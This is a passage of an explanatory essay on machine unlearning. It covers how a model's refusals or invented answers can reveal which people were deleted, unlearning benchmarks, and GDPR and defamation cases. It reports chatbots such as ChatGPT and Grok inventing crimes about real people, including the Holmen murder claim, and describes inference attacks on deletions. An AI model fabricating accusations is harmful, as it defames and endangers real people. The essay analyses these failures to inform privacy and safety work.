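| 20% | 0.47% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 10% |

If the model almost never refuses for other unfamiliar names, an outsider who sees a refusal should consider deletion about 87 times as likely as before. If it refuses equally often for both groups, the outsider learns nothing. The model treats the deleted names the same way in all three rows, so a developer can't measure this leak by testing deleted names alone.

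An invented answer can also be evidence of deletion. If the model refuses to answer about 95 percent of unfamiliar names but invents an answer about 95 percent of deleted ones, an invented answer raises the chance of deletion from 0.1 to 1.9 percent.

The result depends on which names count as "other unfamiliar names". The model may still know the novelist's two books, so it would be fairer to compare her with writers whose books the model knows but whose birthdays it never learned than with people it has never heard of. If the model usually invents birthdays for those writers but refuses for unknown people, refusing to give hers would suggest a deletion, and comparing her with unknown people would hide this.

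Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured the problem using the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They asked questions about the deleted authors, then replaced those authors with newly invented ones and asked again. They scored how much each reply looked like a refusal, based almost entirely on whether it began in the first person and how many negative words it contained. With the original and retrained models, a reply about a deleted author scored higher than one about a new author about half the time, as expected by chance. With models trained to prefer "I don't know" for the deleted authors, it scored higher 61 percent of the time at 1 billion parameters, 73 percent at 3 billion and 88 percent at 8 billion.

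TOFU's training data contain no abstentions, so its models rarely refuse questions about new authors. This makes the test close to the case in the first row of the table. The test shows that refusing only for deleted names reveals which names were deleted, but not that refusals would reveal this if the model also abstained on other unfamiliar names.

The leak can be serious even if the deleted answer stays hidden. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals can reveal which people and questions a model was made to forget. This could expose, for instance, a link between a patient and HIV treatment.

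### Neither confirm nor deny

Government agencies faced this problem long before machine unlearning. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its attempts to stop news organisations from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had such records. In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court didn't rule out this kind of reply, but required the agency to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it couldn't say whether the records existed.

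"Neither confirm nor deny" protects a secret only if the CIA also says it when there is nothing to hide. If the CIA said "we have no records" whenever that was true, "neither confirm nor deny" would mean that it had some. In the calculation above, the reply has to be equally likely whether or not the CIA has records.

A developer could have the model decline to give the birthday of any little-known person, whether or not it knows the date. This hides deletions well, but users lose many correct answers that nobody asked the developer to remove. If the model declines by saying "I don't know," the answer is false whenever the model does know the date. "I don't give out the birthdays of private individuals" avoids this because it is true for everyone the policy covers.

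*Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (2001), by Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti, compares refusing with lying for a database that answers yes-or-no questions. The user knows which facts the database is meant to protect, but not whether they are true.

A database that protects secrets only by refusing to answer must also refuse some questions whose answers are harmless. If it refused to say whether a patient has HIV only when the answer was yes, every refusal would reveal that the patient has HIV, so it must also refuse when the answer is no.

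A database that only lies can run out of safe lies. Suppose it must not let anyone conclude that a patient has HIV or that she has hepatitis, and she has HIV:

1. A user asks whether she has at least one of the two. The database truthfully says yes, which doesn't reveal either in particular.
2. The user asks whether she has HIV. "Yes" reveals it. "No" leaves hepatitis as the only possibility, which is also a conclusion the database has to prevent.

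To avoid this, it has to lie when asked the first question, even though the truth would have been harmless at that point. Biskup and Bonatti later showed that combining the two methods avoids both problems. The database tells the truth when it can, lies when the truth would expose a secret, and refuses to answer when both the truth and the lie would expose one. In the example, it can answer the first question honestly and refuse to answer the second.

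The same logic applies to an unlearned model that invents a birthday. If it says that the novelist was born in June, it must not later call her an Aries. An invented answer is dishonest, and keeping it consistent requires changing more and more of what the model says about her. Biskup and Bonatti's guarantees also cover only what a user can deduce. A language model's answers vary, and an outsider can collect many of them and estimate how likely a fact is without being able to prove it.

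### Giving evidence of a deletion without announcing it

The novelist may want evidence that the developer really deleted her data, while the developer tries to make the deletion invisible to everyone else. Tiwary and colleagues call the ability to provide such evidence auditability. They measure it by comparing the original and unlearned models on each answer:

gap = average over the answer's tokens of ln P_original(token) − ln P_unlearned(token)

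The gap should be large for deleted answers and close to zero for retained ones. Only the developer can calculate it, because only the developer has both models. An outsider compares one model's replies about deleted authors with its replies about other authors. A deletion can therefore be obvious to the developer but hard for an outsider to detect.

They tested eleven unlearning methods on four criteria: forgetting the deleted data, keeping other knowledge, resisting leakage, and auditability. No method met all four in their main comparison, in which each model had to forget 20 TOFU authors. Three methods, including NPO, failed only because the models lost too much other knowledge. The method that trained the model to prefer "I don't know" was the only one that kept enough other knowledge, but it failed on leakage. These results can change with model size. The PDU method scored a perfect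 1 for resisting leakage on the smallest model, but only 0.43 on the largest.

Tiwary and colleagues then tried to meet all four criteria by adding two steps to existing methods:

1. If the gap doesn't already separate deleted from retained answers, train the unlearned model further until it does. The target for deleted answers is a gap of 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less probable than in the original model.
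2. Have the original model write the replies, and use the unlearned model only to check them. If the gap for a draft is too large, reject it and have the original model try again without the draft's content words, up to three times.

On the largest TOFU model with 20 authors to forget, the filter raised the average score for keeping other knowledge from 0.63 to 0.96 and the average leakage score from 0.75 to 0.99. On news articles, where deleted and retained texts have more in common, the filter also blocked correct answers, and the score for keeping other knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

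The leakage scores overstate how well the deletion is hidden. The formula gives a perfect 1 whenever replies about deleted authors look no more abnormal than replies about new ones, even if they look noticeably less abnormal. An outsider could then pick out the deleted authors by looking for the less abnormal replies. When Tiwary and colleagues allowed for this in a separate analysis, an outsider comparing a deleted author with a new one could still identify the deleted one 61 to 65 percent of the time after the second step.

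A more basic problem is that the original model stays in use. It still contains the deleted facts, and the filter only keeps them out of its replies. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the models' parameters might use the gap between the models to extract the deleted data, so the method is unsuitable for models that anyone can download. The audit shows only that the two models give the facts different probabilities, which the developer can arrange by training directly for a large gap. If the novelist wants her birthday erased from the system that answers users, the audit doesn't establish that it has been.

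### People whose data stay in

Even after perfect retraining, someone who saw the earlier version can work out what was deleted. If a database publishes an exact total before and after Alice removes her record, the difference between the totals is her figure. A user who kept the original model's reply of "March" already has the deleted information and doesn't need to infer it from the new model.

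The choice of comparison group can create the same problem. In the earlier example, where the baseline came from four writers in the novelist's village, removing her lowers the probability of March from 25 percent to zero, and anyone who compares the two versions of the model can guess why. With a national baseline of 500,000 births, removing her would change the probability of March by less than 0.0002 percentage points.

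Deleting one person's data can also reveal information about people who did not ask for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. Suppose five writers are 31, 40, 52, 60 and 75 years old, so the median is 52. The oldest asks for her data to be deleted. The rule in the example then picks the lower of the two middle values, so the new median is 40, and publishing it reveals another writer's exact age.

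An exact median always reveals somebody's age, so one could object that it was never private. Cohen and colleagues address this by proving a stronger result about a task that an algorithm can carry out once with differential privacy. With perfect retraining, someone who controls a few records could recover almost all the others by requesting deletions. Matching a retrained model is therefore not a sufficient definition of privacy. Cohen and colleagues constructed the task for this proof, so the result doesn't show how much a language model would reveal after ordinary deletion requests.

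Stricter definitions already existed, but they rule out ordinary services. One requires that everything other people see, from start to finish, look as if Alice had never contributed. A public bulletin board can't satisfy this, because people may have read her message before she removed it. Cohen and colleagues propose instead that someone who sees the first version and then makes deletion requests should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first version and the deleted records already imply. Their definition allows bulletin boards and exact totals, but it protects only the people who stay, because it assumes the observer already knows the deleted records. A developer who also wants to protect the novelist needs a separate test for her.

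There is some experimental evidence that deleting some people's data can reduce privacy for those whose data remains. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) found that after retraining without the deleted pictures, a membership test correctly identified 91 percent of the remaining training pictures in one dataset, up from 80 percent before. These figures don't include how often the test wrongly flagged pictures the model had never seen, so part of the rise could come from the test flagging more pictures overall.

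## Working through one case: a private person asks to be forgotten

Ida Telvane is a dental nurse in a country of 5 million adults. She, the country and all the numbers about them are invented. She was born in the North, the smallest of the country's four regions, and has no criminal convictions.

A language model learned about her from two pages. One is a local newspaper's report on a swimming race, which mentions where she was born. The other is a report on a fraud trial at which she was a witness. In 95 of 100 replies, the model correctly says she was born in the North. But when users ask whether she has a criminal conviction, it says in 30 of 100 replies that she was convicted of fraud. ChatGPT has made a similar mistake about a real person. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, it described a longtime court reporter as a criminal after confusing the reporter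 with the cases they had covered.

Telvane asks the developer to make the model forget her.

### Finding the pages

Removing only the trial report will leave her birthplace in the model's answers, and removing only the race report will leave the accusation of fraud. The developer could reasonably remove every page about her while preserving what the model has learned about surnames, regions and crime in general.

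The developer may not be able to find every page, though. *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, settled a complaint from someone who wanted a copy of all the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that it has no index linking its training data to particular people. It can search for an identifier such as an email address, but this won't find everything about a person. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. Neither page about Telvane gives her email address, so a search for it would miss both.

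### Five baselines

The developer could base the model's replies on any of these:

- **Everyone in the country.** Ten percent of adults were born in the North, and 8 percent have a criminal conviction.
- **People with her surname.** There are 500 other adults called Telvane. Of these, 350 (70 percent) were born in the North and 45 (9 percent) have a conviction.
- **A retrained model.** Without the two pages, the model usually says "I don't know". When it guesses her birthplace, it picks the North 60 percent of the time because it has learned where Telvanes tend to come from.
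- **Other names the model doesn't know.** The developer averages the model's replies about unfamiliar people from all over the country. It abstains just as often for them, but only 10 percent of its guesses are the North.
- **A fixed "I don't know".**

The first two baselines are only probabilities, so suppose the model draws one answer from them for each reply. The table shows the answers this would produce in 100 replies to each question.

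| Baseline | Birthplace: North / another region / "I don't know" | Conviction: yes / no / "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the country | 10 / 90 / 0 | 8 / 92 / 0 |
| People with her surname | 70 / 30 / 0 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Retrained model | 12 / 8 / 80 | 1 / 4 / 95 |
| Other unknown names | 2 / 18 / 80 | 1 / 4 / 95 |
| Fixed "I don't know" | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

"Another region" and "yes" are hallucinations, since both are false. Using her surname instead of the whole country reduces wrong birthplaces from 90 to 30. It helps because Telvanes are much more common in the North:

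(350 / 500,000) / (150 / 4,500,000) = 21

Without the surname, the odds that she was born in the North are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 21 gives 21 to 9, or a probability of 70 percent.

The same calculation for convictions gives a factor of only 1.14, and a difference that small among 500 people could easily be due to chance. The developer should therefore keep the national rate of 8 percent. Even if the rate for Telvanes were reliably higher, the developer might reject this comparison group because surnames often indicate ethnicity. EU insurers can't charge men and women different premiums for much the same reason.

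To judge leakage, an outsider should compare Telvane with other people named Telvane whom the model doesn't know. The model treats them the same way the retrained model treats her, so retraining leaves no clue for someone who sees only the new version. Under either of the first two baselines, the model would name a birthplace for her in every reply, but for other Telvanes in only 20 of 100. The baseline that averages over other unknown names is harder to detect, but in 100 replies the model would place her in the North about twice and another Telvane about 12 times.

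An outsider can learn little from a single "I don't know" about whether the developer deleted her data, because the model gives the same reply about other Telvanes 80 percent of the time. But if the outsider asks 20 times and the replies are independent, the chance of getting "I don't know" every time for another Telvane is only 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. The fixed reply would therefore reveal the deletion to anyone who asks enough times.

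### An accurate rate and a false accusation

If users ask whether each of 100,000 adults has a conviction, and the model answers "yes" at random 8 percent of the time to match the national rate, it will say "yes" about 8,000 of them. That total is right, but because the model picks the people at random, about 7,360 of the 8,000 accusations will be false.

If the model instead gives its most probable answer, it will answer "no" every time and be correct for 92 percent of the people. That is enough to pass a 75 percent threshold for answering. But an employer who relied on it would wrongly believe that 8,000 people with convictions had none.

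The model should say that it has no information about Ida Telvane, rather than state a probability such as "There is an 8 percent chance that Ida Telvane has a criminal conviction." That estimate is well calibrated over all adults, but it would be just as true of any of her neighbours, and many readers would take it as a reason to suspect her in particular.

Even rare guesses add up. The retrained model says "yes" in about 1 in 100 replies, so 100,000 questions would produce about 920 false accusations.

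### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

A real case raises both of our questions. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb quotes the reply in its *Complaint* (2025), which it filed for him with Norway's data protection authority. ChatGPT wrote that Holmen had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, and the age gap it gave between them was close to the real one.

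*The Decoder* says it is still unclear where the correct details came from. A surname can suggest a home town, as Telvane's does, but it is a poor guide to how many sons someone has. The correct details make the false story more believable. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes Holmen as saying, "Some think that there is no smoke without fire." Similarly, if a model gets Telvane's birthplace right and then invents a conviction, the birthplace will help convince readers that it has the right person.

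The circumstances of the reply are in some doubt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the conversation, and that noyb released only a screenshot of the accusation. The outlet couldn't reproduce the accusation with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. According to The Decoder, noyb says other accounts could reproduce it but hasn't shared evidence.

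OpenAI said it was reviewing the case. According to heise online, ChatGPT no longer generates the story, and noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. In late November 2026, noyb still listed the complaint as pending. The Irish regulator now leads the case, and the last entry in the log is from June 2025.

The complaint asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and finetune the model to produce "accurate results" about Holmen. This leaves open which baseline OpenAI should use, because a model could comply either by giving correct facts about him or by saying that it doesn't know who he is. To give correct facts about a private person, OpenAI would first have to collect them, which someone in Telvane's position is unlikely to want.

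### "David Mayer"

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off with the message "I'm unable to produce a response" whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". People then tried other names and found more that had the same effect. These included the names of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*. Turley had written in 2023 that ChatGPT had falsely reported a sexual harassment claim against him, so OpenAI may have blocked his name to prevent a repeat.

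According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later said that one of its tools had flagged the name "David Mayer" by mistake. It declined to say whether this had anything to do with a request to be forgotten. The Independent reported at the time that ChatGPT could write the name again within days, but that several other names still triggered the error.

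If ordinary unfamiliar names never produce the error message, the message is a much stronger clue than "I don't know" that a name has been blocked. It also drew attention to people most users would never have looked up. Because the tool matched names, it blocked answers about every David Mayer, whether or not any of them had asked for this. If the developer blocked "Ida Telvane" in the same way, curious users could look her up with a search engine.

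### What the GDPR asks for

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The privacy group noyb argues that this requirement covers a chatbot's output about a person, and that a general warning about possible mistakes isn't enough to comply.

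Of the five baselines, the fixed "I don't know" fits the accuracy rule best, because it makes no claim about Telvane that could be false. The first two fit it worst if the model turns their probabilities into statements about her. The retrained model would still give a wrong birthplace in 8 of 100 replies and invent a conviction in one. A false statement is still inaccurate when a retrained model would make it too, though a developer could argue that no reasonable step would remove the last few errors.

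The right to erasure in Article 17 concerns the data themselves and applies only on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing. The retrained model is the best standard here because its training data never included the two pages. A model that gives a fixed refusal could still retain everything it learned from those pages.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed some of these questions at Ireland's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could

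- extract their personal data from the model, or
- obtain the data by asking it questions, intentionally or not.

A low average risk is therefore not enough if the model still reveals Telvane's birthplace. For her, this test favours the retrained model. It favours a fixed refusal only if the developer can also show that nobody could extract the information it withholds.

The opinion also says that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model inferred them statistically. So a developer probably can't avoid the law by arguing that a guess about Telvane came from other people's records. Article 10 gives extra protection to data about criminal convictions, which is another reason to decline that question.

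The EDPB lists measures that could help people use their rights, including letting them report memorised data so that the developer can try unlearning techniques. It also mentions output filters and training that attempts to "remove or suppress" personal data. These are examples of safeguards beyond what the law already requires, and the Board doesn't say what a model should answer afterwards.

In practice, developers may have fewer options than the law assumes. In 2024 noyb filed a complaint, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, about a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for a public figure. Christakis presumes in *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* that this was noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to heise online, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. If so, a fixed refusal was the only one of our baselines it could offer. The complaint was still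 pending in late 2025.

Regulators have given little guidance through enforcement. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over ChatGPT, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. That was the only fine counted in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), so none remains. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

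### Court rulings on false statements

People can also sue over false statements under defamation law or similar national rules. Results in the United States have been mixed so far. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes, explains that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the reply, and Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered damage.

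The activist Robby Starbuck settled a similar case with Meta in 2025 and then sued Google, saying that its models had invented accusations against him, including sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware court refused to dismiss the Google suit, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court hasn't yet decided whether Google is liable.

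German courts have been stricter, though in cases about organisations rather than individuals. In September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the campaign group Campact, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. Grok had written that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government.

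A Munich court went further in LG München I (2026). Google's AI summaries had linked two publishers to scams after confusing them with other companies. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, which made Google directly liable. It banned most of the statements, even though Google argued that the text no longer appeared. The court didn't apply the GDPR, which protects only natural persons, because the publishers are companies. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal.

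None of these decisions supports a particular baseline for a person like Telvane. They concern what a system said, so "I don't know" is safe whether the information about her has been removed from the model or is only being withheld. Under the Munich approach, it would be risky to copy a retrained model that sometimes invents convictions. The Georgia ruling is more lenient, but partly because the journalist in that case didn't believe the reply, and a developer can't count on every reader to be so careful.

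By the time of the Munich ruling, Google's summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Such a warning may help a business whose customers have seen the accusation. But if a model replied that Telvane "was not the defendant in the fraud trial", strangers would learn of a trial they had never heard of and might infer that somebody had complained.

### A target for each question

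The developer can treat the two questions differently. For her birthplace, it can ask the original model about other Telvanes the model doesn't know and use the average of the model's replies as the target. This gives much the same result as retraining, and the developer doesn't have to find every page about her to set the target. The model would abstain in 80 of 100 replies and name a wrong region in 8. If that is too many errors, the developer should first teach the model to abstain more often about all unfamiliar people, so that its replies about her still don't stand out.

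For convictions, the developer can have the model decline to discuss any private person's criminal record, whether or not it knows of one. The model would then stop accusing Telvane, and its refusal wouldn't single her out.

The developer then has to test for rare accusations, which takes more than a few dozen questions. If the model makes no accusation in 300 independent replies, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 replies with no accusation. Some of the questions should mention the fraud trial, because a model that declines a direct question about her record might still name her when a user asks who was convicted.
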